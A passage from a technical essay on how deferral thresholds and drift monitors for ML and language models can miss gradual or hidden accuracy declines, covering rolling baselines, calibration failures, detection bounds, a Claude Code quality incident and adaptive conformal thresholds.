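*Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* (Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt, 2026) proves a general version of what happens in the example. A control chart raises an alarm when a measurement is more than k standard deviations from the average of a reference period. Suppose the reference period is the last w measurements, and the measurements jump to a new level and stay there. Alarms are then more likely than usual only during the first w steps. After that, the whole reference period comes from the new level, so the newest measurement is no further from the average than it would have been before the jump. The proof assumes independent measurements whose distribution shifts without changing shape.

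This limit applies whatever the size of the jump, even to statistics that accumulate evidence over time. CUSUM, a standard method that adds up small deviations until the total is large enough for an alarm, keeps only the total it built up while the reference period was filling with new measurements.

A percentile rule also removes a useful warning sign, the number of cases on which the model is unsure. *On the Reliable Detection of Concept Drift from Streaming Unlabeled Data* (Sethi and Kantardzic, 2017) presents MD3, a detector that tracks this number alone and signals a change when it departs from normal. MD3 was designed to avoid the expense of labeling. In tests on ten datasets, it performed about as well as a detector with all the labels and raised far fewer false alarms than detectors that looked only at the inputs.

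In the running example, the number of cases below 0.9 rises from 400 to 1,000 after the decline, an increase MD3 would presumably detect. The percentile rule moves the boundary so that about 400 cases always fall below it, which makes the count uninformative.

Doku gives an example with film ratings. By definition, 5% of a system's predictions on its training data had errors above the 95th percentile. On later ratings, new users and new films, 14–16% of predictions had errors above that same value. Recomputing the percentile on the new data would have brought the figure back to 5% without improving a single prediction. (These were measured errors, not confidence scores, but percentiles work the same way for both.)

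Freezing the reference period can cause false alarms, though. Helm and colleagues simulated five agents that asked each other questions, some of whose correct answers changed over time. Alarm limits frozen after an early period kept triggering alarms as the agents learned, even though nothing was wrong. Limits based on the last 200 steps rarely did. Helm and colleagues therefore consider rolling limits necessary for systems that keep learning, but the adjustment to recent behavior that prevents these false alarms also lets the limits absorb a decline.

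### Falls too slow to trigger the rule

A gradual decline may not cause even a temporary rise in deferrals. This can happen under the rule that defers a case when its score is more than a margin d below a weighted running average, where λ is again the weight that the average gives to the past. For simplicity, suppose that all cases are alike and that the score falls by r from each case to the next.

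Let g be the gap between the average and the score when a case arrives. Updating the average closes a share 1 − λ of the gap, leaving λg. The next score is lower by r, so

new gap = λg + r.

The gap starts at zero and grows until each update closes as much of it as the next fall adds, which happens when (1 − λ)g = r. It therefore settles at

g = r/(1 − λ),

and never exceeds the margin if r ≤ d(1 − λ).

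With λ = 0.99 and a margin of 0.05, the limit is 0.0005 per case. If the score falls by 0.0004 per case, the gap never exceeds 0.04, so the rule defers nothing, however far the score eventually falls. Over 1,000 cases the score falls by 0.4, for instance from 0.95 to 0.55.

A longer memory lets the rule catch slower declines, but it still misses those that are slow enough. At λ = 0.999, a fall of 0.00005 per case goes unflagged and adds up to the same loss of 0.4 after 8,000 cases. Another option is to delay the average, as *Fault detection in propulsion motors in the presence of concept drift* (2024) does so that a developing fault doesn't immediately become part of what counts as normal. If the fall per case is r, a delay of l cases adds rl to the gap. With λ = 0.99, a delay of 400 cases reduces the fastest decline that goes unflagged from 0.0005 to 0.0001 per case. Either change also makes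 the rule slower to adapt after a harmless update.

The lag has even less effect in the running example, where the scores vary. The best cases score 0.08 above the average, so with a margin of 0.05 the average would have to lag by 0.13 before the system deferred any of them. If the whole decline of 0.15 is spread evenly over one week, the average lags by only 0.015 at λ = 0.99. Apart from random variation, the system defers 400 cases that week and every week after.

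Measuring the drop in standard deviations makes the rule less sensitive to a steady trend, because the trend spreads out the reference scores. Once scores have fallen by r per case throughout a long window of W cases, the newest score is about rW/2 below their average, and their standard deviation is about rW/√12. The ratio is √3, or about 1.7, however fast the scores are falling. A rule that defers at two standard deviations would therefore not defer. Ordinary variation between cases adds to the standard deviation and makes the trend even harder to detect.

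A percentile rule reacts only slightly to a gradual fall in scores. Suppose scores follow a bell curve with the example's standard deviation of 0.11, their average falls by 0.15 over ten weeks, and the system defers any case whose score would rank in the lowest 10% of the last 1,000. The deferral rate rises to about 11.2%, which adds 12 reviews a week, about as much as the weekly count varies by chance.

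The same kind of average can detect a slow decline if it is compared with a fixed baseline instead of being used as the baseline. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) describes a method that keeps a running average of recent errors and compares it with a fixed error rate set under normal conditions. A slow rise in errors moves the average away from the fixed rate, so the method can detect gradual changes as well as abrupt ones.

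Some systems compare a fast average with a slow one. *Finite-Cadence Refresh Equilibria for Streaming Prior-Anchored Ridge* (2026) does so with the squared errors of a regression model that updates continually. The paper notes that if a drift outlasts the slow average's memory, both averages move towards the same level and the signal disappears. One variant stops updating the slow average whenever the fast one moves more than a small margin away from it. This preserves the evidence of a sudden change, but by the formula above, a slow enough change would never push the fast average past the margin, so the slow average would keep following it.

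### When a fixed share of reviews is too small

A percentile rule fixes the deferral rate before anyone knows the error rate. But at any fixed deferral rate, a high enough base error rate makes the error target impossible to meet, however well the system chooses which cases to defer.

With q for the deferral rate and α for the error target, rearranging the earlier formula for the minimum deferral rate shows that the target is out of reach unless

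base error rate ≤ α + q(1 − α).

A system that defers 10% of cases can meet a 5% error target only if its base error rate is at most 14.5%. If a model starts at 13%, as in the running example, and gets only slightly worse, "defer the lowest 10%" can't meet the target even with perfect ranking. For a 10% target, the limit is 19%. The average base error rate was above that limit on seven of the eight datasets that Kotte tested, so a system deferring 10% of cases could not have met a 10% target on any of them.

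A model can miss the target even when its base error rate is below the limit. In the running example, the deferral rate is 40% and the target is 5%, so the limit is 43%. After the decline, the base error rate is 28%, well under the limit, yet 20% of the answers the model keeps are wrong. The target allows 30 mistakes among the 600 kept answers, so the 400 deferred cases would have to include at least 250 of the 280 mistakes, but they include only 160.

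The difference comes from ranking. Kotte divides the deferrals a system needs into an unavoidable minimum, an amount that depends on how the losses are distributed, and an amount that depends on how well the score ranks cases. When every answer is either right or wrong, the loss-distribution amount is zero. Before the decline, the minimum for a 5% error target was 8.4% of cases, and the system needed to defer 40%. After the decline, the minimum was 24.2%, but the system needed to defer everything because even its best group of cases was only 80% right.

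### Walking robots with failing sensors

Hong (2026), in *The Boiling Frog Threshold*, tested how fast a system's inputs have to deteriorate before a comparison with its own past raises an alarm. For each of four simulated walking robots (HalfCheetah, Hopper, Walker2d and Ant), a neural network predicted the next sensor readings, and the size of its prediction error was the warning signal. After 300 normal steps in each run, Hong added to the velocity readings an error that grew by ε per step for up to 700 steps.

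Three families of detectors compared the prediction error with its level in the first 300 steps. One used a running average measured in standard deviations, another the variance, and the third a percentile. In each family, detectors almost never reacted to drift slower than a certain rate ε and almost always reacted to faster drift.

The boundary depended on the robot and the detector's settings. For HalfCheetah, it ranged from 0.0003 to 0.004 across settings of the running-average detector. Enlarging the prediction network cut HalfCheetah's normal prediction error from 0.254 to 0.145 but did not move the boundary. Hong's explanation is that a more accurate network's errors also vary less, and because the detector divides by that variability, the detector does not benefit from the added accuracy.

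These tests used a frozen reference period, so they cover self-comparison but not a rolling baseline. At ε = 0.0003, the readings are off by 0.21 after 700 steps. If a detector reacts once the readings are off by some fixed amount, a slower drift would also trigger it in a longer run, so the boundary partly reflects how long Hong waited. With a rolling baseline, a longer run would not help, because the gap between the readings and the baseline stops growing.

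Hopper, which moves on one leg, posed a different problem because it fell before the detectors had enough data. They needed about 50 steps, but at ε = 0.05 it fell an average of 25 steps after the drift began, and no detector raised an alarm. Hopper also fell in about half of the runs with almost no drift, so the drift did not cause every fall. Still, a monitor that has to accumulate evidence cannot protect a system that can fail within a few steps. A deference rule for such a system has to stop individual actions.

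#### Is periodic drift invisible?

Hong also tested an error that rose and fell in a cycle of 100 steps. No detector reacted to it at any intensity, and Hong concludes that periodic drift is "fundamentally invisible" to monitors based on prediction error. The experiment doesn't establish this, partly because the two kinds of drift differed in size. The steady drift grew to 700ε by the end of the run, while the periodic drift never exceeded ε. At ε = 0.01, where those peaks were 7 and 0.01, Hong reports that the signal's power was about 202 times its normal level with steady drift and 0.8 times with periodic drift.

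The size of the drift explains much of the difference, but probably not all of it. The strongest periodic drift peaked at 0.5, more than twice the 0.21 that steady drift reached at HalfCheetah's lowest boundary, yet no detector reacted to it. Hong suggests that positive and negative deviations cancel out, but the signal is a squared error, so large deviations in either direction should raise it. The Walker2d detectors raised false alarms in 12–44% of runs with almost no drift, so their detection rate of about zero under periodic drift is also surprising.

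Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection*, worked out which changes a detector misses when it compares two windows of data. They assumed unlimited data and a measure that registers any difference between the windows. With a frozen reference window, the detector misses a change only if the change repeats exactly over the length of the current window and has the same average as the reference data. If both windows slide, repeating over that length is enough. If the reference window keeps growing, the detector catches every change after the initial period.

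In simulations with a current window of 100 samples, a periodic change went undetected with a frozen reference of 100 samples but was detected with one of 150. Hong's detection windows were all shorter than the drift's 100-step cycle, so this theory gives no reason to expect the drift to go undetected. But it can't rule out Hong's result, because those detectors received only a summary of the prediction error, not the sensor data.

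Operators can use these blind spots to ignore changes they expect. Hinder and colleagues looked for leaks in a water network where demand follows daily and weekly cycles. One-day windows flagged weekends, while one-week windows mainly flagged the leak. Similarly, if a system's cases are always harder on Mondays, a reference period of whole weeks would keep the usual Monday dip from distorting its baseline.

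### What to log

A defender of self-relative thresholds can reply that abrupt declines are visible. In the running example, the reviewers get 1,000 cases in the first week instead of 400, which should lead someone to investigate. *Q-TRACE* (2026), a system for detecting attacks on quantum encryption links, relies partly on such bursts. It compares recent measurements with the 48 windows just before them, so an abrupt change is fully visible for a while. Because this comparison could miss a slower change, the system also compares measurements with those taken when the link first went into service.

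Whether anyone notices the burst depends on the interval over which the operator counts deferrals. The tie-deferring rule in the example produces 600 extra reviews with a reference period of 1,000 cases, but only 60 with a period of 100. In a monthly report on 4,000 cases, those 60 would raise the deferral rate from 40% to 41.5%. The operator should therefore count deferrals over intervals no longer than the reference period.

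The log should also include the deferrals that the rule triggered, not just the completed reviews. If the staff can review only 400 cases a week and the system answers the remaining deferred cases itself, the number of reviews stays at 400 a week throughout the decline.

After the burst, the deferral rate returns to normal, but the threshold has dropped from 0.80 to 0.65, the average score has dropped from 0.87 to 0.72, and the share of cases scoring below 0.9 has risen from 40% to 100%. If the scores are calibrated, the operator can also work out the new error rate from the log. The cases the model keeps score 0.80, so it gets one in five of them wrong. To track all this, the operator needs to log the model version and the time, raw score, threshold and decision for every case, including deferred ones.

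Saeed and colleagues record several further signals for each decision, including the total probability the model gives to valid options and how far the input is from a set of familiar inputs. They run three statistical tests on the stream of decisions and set each alarm level by simulation so that at most 5% of unchanged streams cause a false alarm.

An alarm on any of these quantities still needs something to compare them with. Google Cloud's *Introduction to Model Monitoring* describes comparing current data with either the training data or earlier data from the system in use. Heinrichs (2023), in *Monitoring Machine Learning Models*, argues for an alarm only when quality differs from a target by more than a set tolerance, such as 1 percentage point from an accuracy of 95%. Without a tolerance, even a trivial change will trigger an alarm once there are enough data. Heinrichs allows confidence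 as the measure of quality when nobody reports whether answers were right.

Detecting a slow decline requires a fixed target. A model that loses 0.9 percentage points of accuracy a month never exceeds a 1-point tolerance measured from the month before, but it loses nearly 11 points in a year.

Scores alone can't show whether the model has got worse. If an update lowered every score in the example by 0.15 but left accuracy unchanged, the burst, the new threshold and the new average would be the same as in a real decline. The reviews can show the difference if the system logs the answer it would have given to each deferred case. In the first week, the reviewers see all 1,000 cases. They would agree with 870 of the model's answers if only the scores had changed, but with 720 if the model had got worse.

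## When confidence stays high while accuracy falls

In the last example, the fixed threshold protected the operator because the model's scores fell along with its accuracy. Now suppose that the model gets worse by the same amount but its scores stay where they were:

| Confidence score | Cases | Right before | Right after | Decision under both rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 600 | 570 | 480 | Answer |
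| 0.80 | 300 | 240 | 195 | Defer |
| 0.60 | 100 | 60 | 45 | Defer |

The rules "defer below 0.9" and "defer the lowest 40%" both still send the same 400 cases to review, but the model now gets 120 of the other 600 wrong. The error rate on answered cases rises from 5% to 20%, and the weekly cost from 700 units to 1,600. Deferrals do not spike in the first week, and the threshold, the average score and the share of cases below 0.9 all stay the same. A threshold certified on the first week's data would fail in the same way.

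The reviews still contain some evidence of the drop in accuracy. If the system logs what it would have answered, the reviewers now agree with 240 of its 400 deferred answers instead of 300. But agreement fell only because accuracy fell in every group. If accuracy had fallen only on the cases scored 0.95, the reviewers would still agree with 300, and the model would still make 120 mistakes a week on the cases they never see.

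### A collapse within one conversation

A language model in a long conversation usually works from the whole transcript, including its own earlier replies. If one of those replies is wrong, later ones can build on it without visible contradiction. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (Şenol, 2026) measures how much this lowers accuracy and tests whether a monitor could detect the loss.

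In the first experiment, three models attempted 48 arithmetic problems, each revealed piece by piece over four to nine turns. Keeping the model's own replies in the transcript, instead of only the user's messages, lowered GPT-4o-mini's success on the final answer from 90% to 69% and Mistral-7B's from 35% to 6%. Llama-4 Scout's fell from 96% to 85%, but that drop could be due to chance.

The second experiment used 100-turn dialogues about budgets, warehouse stock, laboratory protocols and project schedules. Each turn included some events, such as a delivery or a correction, and a question whose answer a program could compute exactly. Later questions might be harder, so Şenol first measured each model's accuracy on single questions at different difficulty levels, then fixed the levels for each dialogue in advance. Each model worked through 30 dialogues with the full transcript, and again with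 only the latest message and a correct summary of the current state.

| Model | Transcript, turns 1–5 | Transcript, turns 6–20 | Transcript, turns 21–100 | Summary, turns 21–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 61% | 25% | 9% | 65% |
| Llama-3 70B | 60% | 31% | 11% | 69% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 61% | 31% | 8% | 71% |

Harder questions do not explain the collapse. In the dialogues where the questions stayed easy, accuracy after turn 20 was 10–14% with the transcript and 82–86% with the summary.

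Şenol also tracked three measures that an operator could compute without knowing the right answers. Stability is how similarly worded several replies to the same prompt are. Coherence is the absence of contradictions between consecutive reasoning steps. Consistency is how often the repeated replies give the same answer. Between the first five turns and the last twenty, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 61% to 8%, but its stability rose from 0.94 to 0.98 and its coherence fell only from 0.54 to 0.47.

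GPT-4o-mini's consistency, the share of pairs of its repeated answers that agreed, fell from 0.79 to 0.64 late in the dialogues, when the model was right on only one question in twelve. Most of that drop came long after most of the accuracy was lost, and between turns 6 and 15 consistency rose while accuracy halved. This matters for deference because agreement between repeated answers is a common confidence score, used for example in the Google DeepMind fact-checking experiment.

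A self-relative rule has a further problem here, because accuracy starts to fall before any reference period can form. By the end of a 20-turn reference period, most of the accuracy is gone, and the low level becomes the baseline. Accuracy collapsed even in the dialogues that Şenol had designed as unchanging reference material. As a result, for most versions of the monitor that tracked accuracy itself, no alarm threshold kept false alarms to 5%. An operator who had measured accuracy turn by turn on practice dialogues could do better with a crude rule, such as handing over every conversation after ten turns.

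The three models in the second experiment are small or old. Şenol tried a stronger one, Gemma 4 31B, but it was too accurate even on the hardest questions available, so the size of the collapse is weak evidence about frontier models. Stability and consistency were complete only for GPT-4o-mini. Şenol also didn't test the model's word probabilities or semantic entropy, either of which might have given a warning. Because the summary shortened the prompt, removed the model's earlier replies and supplied a correct state all at once, the experiment can't show which of these changes preserved accuracy.

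### The smallest drop a monitor can detect

With the correct summary, the early collapse disappears, leaving only the difficulty changes Şenol had scheduled. Monitors developed on GPT-4o-mini did poorly on the other two models. One that tracked actual accuracy detected the change in 6 of 18 dialogues for Llama-3 and 1 of 18 for Gemma 3. One that tracked coherence raised an alarm in 11 of those 18 dialogues for Llama-3 and 16 for Gemma 3, but it also raised an alarm in some of the 12 dialogues where nothing changed, 6 for Llama-3 and 3 for Gemma 3.

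Part of the reason is that a single conversation contains few answers. Suppose a monitor averages the last W answers from each of m conversations, scoring right answers 1 and wrong ones 0, and raises an alarm when the average falls below a threshold. Accuracy is p₀ before the change and p₁ after it. Chance gives the average a standard deviation of σ₀/√(mW) before the change and σ₁/√(mW) after it, where σ₀ = √(p₀(1 − p₀)) and σ₁ = √(p₁(1 − p₁)).

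The threshold has to be far enough below p₀ that chance rarely triggers it. For a 5% false-alarm rate, that distance is 1.64 standard deviations. The new accuracy then has to be far enough below the threshold that the average usually falls under it. For an 80% chance of detection, that distance is 0.84 standard deviations. Adding the two distances gives Şenol's bound:

p₀ − p₁ ≥ (1.64 σ₀ + 0.84 σ₁) / √(mW).

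If accuracy starts at 80% and the alarm uses the last 20 answers from one conversation, the threshold is about 65%, so 13 or fewer right answers trigger it. Accuracy has to fall to about 56%, a drop of 24 points, before the alarm has a four-in-five chance of going off. Pooling conversations makes smaller drops detectable, but only with the square root of their number, so halving the detectable drop takes about four times as many conversations.

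| Conversations pooled | Smallest detectable drop, one check | Same, with 67 checks | Smallest drop caught reliably in simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 points | 38 points | about 50 points |
| 6 | 10 points | 15 points | 20 points |
| 18 | 5 points | 9 points | 10 points |

The third column is for a monitor that checks after every turn from 34 to 100. It has 67 chances to raise a false alarm, so each check needs a stricter threshold. The last column comes from simulations of the detectors in the study, which had to react within 33 turns. The scheduled changes lowered accuracy by 10 to 30 points, too little for those detectors to catch reliably in a single conversation. The bound also assumes independent answers. If mistakes come in runs, the smallest detectable drop is larger.

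These limits apply even to a monitor that has a correctness label for every answer, so the lack of labels was not the only obstacle. But they don't explain the missed collapse. Accuracy fell by 50 points, and when accuracy starts at 60%, one conversation is enough to detect a drop of about 27 points. The monitor missed the collapse because it had no normal period for comparison.

Pooling six real dialogues at a time let the accuracy monitor detect all three kinds of scheduled change for both Llama-3 and Gemma 3. However, Şenol had only two unchanged pools per model to check for false alarms, and one of Gemma 3's pools set off a false alarm.

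### Overconfidence in newer models

Accuracy falls with long inputs in many other models. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) compared 26 models' answers about collections of documents at two lengths. Increasing the length from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens lowered accuracy by a median of 10.4 percentage points. Most models also invented answers more often when asked about things the documents never mentioned. For GLM 4.5 Air, the rate of invented answers rose from 3% to 12%. A model should decline such questions, so the extra text made most models worse at deferring as well as at answering.

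Extra text in a prompt can also lead a model to do less of the checking that would expose a mistake. *Reasoning Shift* (Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev, 2026) put passages of Shakespeare before unrelated problems. On a set of difficult science questions, gpt-oss-120b's accuracy fell from 78% to 58%, and its reasoning shrank from about 10,800 tokens to 3,700. Gemini 3 Flash also reasoned less on those questions, but its accuracy stayed at 90%. On math problems with the added text, Qwen3-32B reached its first candidate answer only 12% sooner, but its reasoning after that point was 36% shorter.

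Rodionov and colleagues then removed the last 64 tokens from pieces of reasoning and had the model write 64 new ones. With no irrelevant text in the prompt, the model ended its reasoning within those 64 tokens 21% of the time. With 16,000 irrelevant tokens, that rose to 46%, and the model used words such as "wait" and "but" about half as often. The reasoning up to that point was identical, so the added text made the model stop sooner. Models also stated maximum confidence more often with the extra context, even though it tended to make them less accurate.

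Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, tested six flagship models on 41 questions about invented financial documents. Each model answered three times with only the relevant documents and three times with the whole collection, and stated its confidence from 0 to 100. All six were less accurate with the whole collection, by 4 to 18 percentage points. The published results for two of the models show what a rule of "defer below 90" would have done (leaving out four of Fable 5's answers, which had no numerical confidence):

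| Model and documents | Accuracy on all answers | Deferral rate | Answered-case error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, relevant only | 89% | 21% | 5% |
| Fable 5, whole collection | 81% | 31% | 11% |
| GPT-5.6-sol, relevant only | 83% | 0% | 17% |
| GPT-5.6-sol, whole collection | 79% | 4% | 19% |

Fable 5's confidence fell enough to raise the deferral rate by half, but the error rate on the answers it kept still doubled. A percentile rule that kept deferring the lowest 21% would have let through more mistakes, with an error rate of about 14%. GPT-5.6-sol's average confidence was about 98 in both conditions. Its few less confident answers were mostly wrong, so the percentile rule would have caught most of the additional mistakes. The model's main problem was that 17% of its most confident answers were wrong to begin with.

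These percentages are based on few mistakes (5 and 9 for Fable 5's kept answers). The automatic grader also rejected some correct answers because of their format. Across all six models, 72% of the wrong answers in the harder condition had a confidence of 80 or more, but a provisional regrading lowered this to about 50%.

Fable 5's behavior was a clearer warning sign than its confidence. When it searched the whole collection, it made more than twice as many tool calls as before and ran out of its search budget on 55% of the questions, up from none. It answered 72% of those questions correctly, compared with 87% of the questions it answered before the budget ran out. A deference rule could have the system hand over a case when it exhausts its search budget.

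A change in the type of work can also make confidence less reliable. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) asked GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 how confident they were before and after solving problems. Confidence was often more reliable after solving, but on logic problems the average gap between Claude's confidence and its accuracy grew from 34 points before solving to 47 after, and the AUROC fell from 0.77 to 0.70. On trivia questions, the gap was smaller and changed less. A system that had mostly handled trivia could therefore become much more overconfident if it began to receive logic problems.

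Replacing a model with a newer one is another risk. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) scored 15 models by the average squared difference between their stated probability and the result, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better, and guessing among four options with a stated confidence of 25% scores about 0.19. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.10, but five models did worse than guessing. The worst was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite at 0.37, behind Google's previous generation. The score reflects accuracy as well as calibration, but operators still cannot assume that a newer model's confidence is at least as trustworthy as an older one's.

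A model can lose its calibration on the same questions if the operator changes how it runs. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) tested eight models with compressed weights and a fixed level of randomness in their output. On the most affected of four datasets, prediction sets calibrated under those settings included the right answer 90% of the time. Sets calibrated under other settings included it 64% of the time on average, and 51% with the worst choice of settings. On the most stable dataset, the average for sets calibrated under other settings stayed within a few points of the target.

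### Why unlabelled data cannot reveal every decline

Most of these declines came with a visible change, such as a longer transcript or a larger collection of documents, that a monitor could in principle have noticed even if the confidence score didn't reveal it. Some declines come with no such visible change. Guan, Bates and Zhou (2025), in *Keeping Medical AI Healthy*, distinguish covariate shift, in which the cases change but the right answer for each kind of case does not, from concept shift, in which the right answers change. Their example of the latter is a new clinical guideline that gives the same patient a different diagnosis.

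Suppose the guideline changes but the hospital's patients do not. The model makes the same predictions with the same scores, so a monitor that uses only the inputs, predictions and scores is exactly as likely to raise an alarm after the change as before it. If the monitor has a 5% chance of a false alarm, it has a 5% chance of detecting the change, however far accuracy has fallen.

More unlabelled data would not help detect this kind of decline, and neither would a second model trained on the old diagnoses or a more detailed analysis of the original model. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (Mougan Navarro, 2025) proposes tracking how much each input contributes to the predictions. This can reveal changes in how the model treats new cases, but the contributions depend only on the model and its inputs, and the guideline changes neither.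 Detecting the decline requires some information about the new right answers.

Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, tested a combination of label-free indicators on about 590,000 transactions from a fraud-detection dataset. The combination detected every change that affected the inputs, but missed every change in the link between inputs and fraud that left the inputs the same. This problem is especially serious for fraud because criminals deliberately imitate legitimate purchases, and it can take days or months to learn which transactions were fraudulent.

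### What label-free monitors assume

Label-free monitors can still be useful if accuracy is related to something the operator can measure. Confidence-based performance estimation, a method from the open-source monitoring library NannyML, relies on calibration. If the scores are true probabilities, their average is the expected accuracy. The method works in the running example's earlier decline, when the scores fall along with accuracy. In the decline with unchanged scores, its estimate stays at 87% while accuracy falls to 72%.

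Solozobov calls this problem circular because the estimate depends on calibration, which is lost when the right answers change. The estimate is usually too high. Guan and colleagues cite a study of seven models that predicted kidney injury over nine years. The models continued to rank patients about as well as before, but their probabilities drifted away from the actual rates. A percentile rule could have kept choosing sensible patients to review, while the average score gave a wrong estimate of the models' performance.

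A change in the mix of cases can make the estimate wrong, just as it can invalidate a certified threshold. If hard cases become more common among those with a given score, the model is right less often at that score, but the estimate stays the same. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) cites earlier work in which confidence-based estimates of accuracy got worse when the data changed naturally. In Sánchez's test, Fable 5's average confidence fell by about 4 points when its accuracy fell by 9, and GPT-5.6-sol's fell by less than 1 point when its accuracy fell by 4.

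Another approach looks for disagreement between models. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, developed a monitor called D3M that generates the other opinions from the model itself:

1. Train the model so that its last layer produces a range of plausible outputs for each case. The average of that range gives the model's normal prediction.
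2. Take a sample of familiar cases and draw many alternative sets of predictions from the range. Record how often the set that disagrees most with the normal predictions differs from them.
3. Repeat this on many samples of familiar cases to learn how much disagreement is normal.
4. In operation, compute the same maximum for a batch of new cases, and raise an alarm if it is higher than, say, 95% of the recorded values.

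The recorded values stay fixed, so a slow decline can't change what counts as normal. With a 95% cutoff, about 5% of batches cause a false alarm when the cases haven't changed. The method assumes that the model does worse on the kinds of cases where its training leaves room for several answers, because the alternatives disagree more only on those cases.

Nguyen and colleagues tested D3M on heart-disease records, small photographs, tissue slides from different hospitals and hospital admissions. Unlike monitors that react to any change in the inputs, D3M rarely raised an alarm over harmless changes. It detected harmful ones about as well as earlier methods, several of which need access to the training data during operation. But D3M's alternative models all learn from the same training data, so after a new guideline they would all give the same outdated diagnosis.

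Models from different companies often fail on the same questions, though they might give more independent opinions. Sánchez measured how closely the six models' successes and failures matched, with 0 meaning no relationship and 1 a perfect match. The average for pairs of models was 0.43, or 0.21 after the provisional regrading. Two models can disagree even when both are wrong, so this average doesn't directly measure how many mistakes comparing their answers would miss. But the overlap makes agreement between two companies' models weaker evidence that an answer is correct than if their mistakes were unrelated.

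### A drop in quality that tests missed

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes to the company's coding agent that went wrong in March and April 2026. On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning to reduce delays. Internal tests had shown only a slight loss of quality, but users complained, and the company reversed the change on April 7.

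The second problem was a bug. From March 26, the software was supposed to clear the model's old reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Instead, it cleared the reasoning on every later turn, so the model continued with less and less memory of why it had made its earlier choices. Human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test, and use by Anthropic's own staff all missed the bug. Finding the cause took more than a week.

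On April 16, Anthropic added a prompt instruction limiting text between tool calls to 25 words and most final replies to 100. Weeks of testing had found no loss of quality. During an investigation, the company removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a wider set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop. It withdrew the instruction on April 20.

Users noticed the decline first. Anthropic began investigating their reports in early March but at first could not distinguish them from normal variation in feedback, and neither its tests nor its internal use reproduced the problems. Each change affected different users at different times, which made the pattern look inconsistent. The account doesn't include confidence scores, so readers can't tell whether a deference rule would have been triggered. But the bug also prevented the system from reusing stored work, a side effect that was measurable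 without labels and that Anthropic believes caused some users to reach their usage limits sooner.

The company had missed a decline before. Willison (2025), a software developer and blogger, quotes its report on three earlier bugs, in which the company said its evaluations had failed to capture what users were experiencing. One reason was that Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, so a test that scores only the final result can miss them. Privacy controls also limited engineers' access to the conversations where users had encountered the problem.

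Repeating the same labelled questions every day gives a more direct measure of whether a model has changed. In *We measured Opus 5.5 for 30 days. Here's what we found*, the developer NinjaHawk (2026) screened 2,336 questions by giving each to Claude Opus 5.5 four times. The model was right in all four attempts or wrong in all four on about 97% of them. These questions would reveal little about a small change, so the daily test used 78 of the others. Accuracy was 58.4% in the first ten days, 59.2% in the next ten and 57.1% in the last ten.

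The standard error of each comparison was 1.8 points, so the final difference could easily be due to chance. By the standards in Şenol's bound, a real drop would have to be about 4.5 points for this test to detect it four times out of five. The 78 questions are also fixed, so the score reflects only the model and would stay the same if an operator's own cases became harder or the right answers to them changed.

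## Thresholds corrected by observed errors

A daily test on fixed questions can show that a model has changed, but someone still has to move the threshold. An error-tracking threshold moves automatically, rising after each mistake and falling slightly after every other case, while the error target stays fixed. A self-relative threshold also moves, but in response to the system's own scores, so it can fall when the model gets worse.

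The best-known method of this kind is adaptive conformal inference. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, designed it for prediction sets that should miss the right answer in only a share α of cases. The method uses a working value, α_t, in place of α and corrects it after every case:

α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − err_t).

Here err_t is 1 if the set missed the right answer and 0 otherwise, and γ is the step size. A miss lowers α_t, which makes the next set larger. Each set's cutoff is a percentile of past scores, which measure how far earlier predictions were from the truth, and α_t determines which percentile. The method can therefore use a rolling reference period, as a self-relative rule does, but mistakes change which percentile it uses.

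Quantile tracking, the simplest method in *Conformal PID Control for Time Series Prediction* (2023), moves the cutoff directly. For a deference rule with threshold τ, the update becomes

τ_{t+1} = τ_t + η(err_t − α),

where η is the step size and err_t is 1 if the system answered case t and was wrong, and 0 if it was right or deferred. With a target of 10% and a step size of 0.1, each mistake raises the threshold by 0.09 and every other case lowers it by 0.01:

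| Case | Threshold before | Score | What happens | Threshold after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.79 | 0.80 | Answers, right | 0.78 |
| 2 | 0.78 | 0.80 | Answers, wrong | 0.87 |
| 3 | 0.87 | 0.80 | Defers | 0.86 |
| 4 | 0.86 | 0.95 | Answers, wrong | 0.95 |
| 5 | 0.95 | 0.95 | Answers, right | 0.94 |

The step size has to suit the scale of the scores. If a model update compressed all the scores to between 0.96 and 0.995, a single step of 0.09 would move the threshold past all of them. *Error-quantified Conformal Inference for Time Series* (2025) describes the common remedy of multiplying the step size by the range of recent scores.

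### Why the error rate settles at the target

Over the five cases the threshold rose by 0.15, which is the step size times the number of mistakes above target: 0.1 × (2 − 0.5). The same sum works for any number of cases T:

τ_{T+1} − τ_1 = η(mistakes − αT).

Dividing by ηT and rearranging gives

mistakes / T = α + (τ_{T+1} − τ_1) / (ηT).

The threshold never exceeds 1 + η. Once it passes 1, no score reaches it, so the system defers every case and makes no mistakes, and the threshold falls again. The error rate therefore exceeds the target by at most (1 + η − τ_1)/(ηT), which shrinks towards zero as the number of cases T grows.

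The argument assumes nothing about the cases or the model, so it holds even if the model gets worse, the right answers change, or the scores are random numbers. With random scores, though, the system may have to defer often to meet the target. If the model answers everything and still makes fewer mistakes than the target allows, the threshold falls to the bottom of the scale and the error rate stays below the target.

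Larger steps correct the threshold sooner but make it swing more from case to case. If the threshold starts at 0.79, a step size of 0.1 limits the excess to 0.3 percentage points after 1,000 cases, while a step size of 0.005 limits it to 4.3 points.

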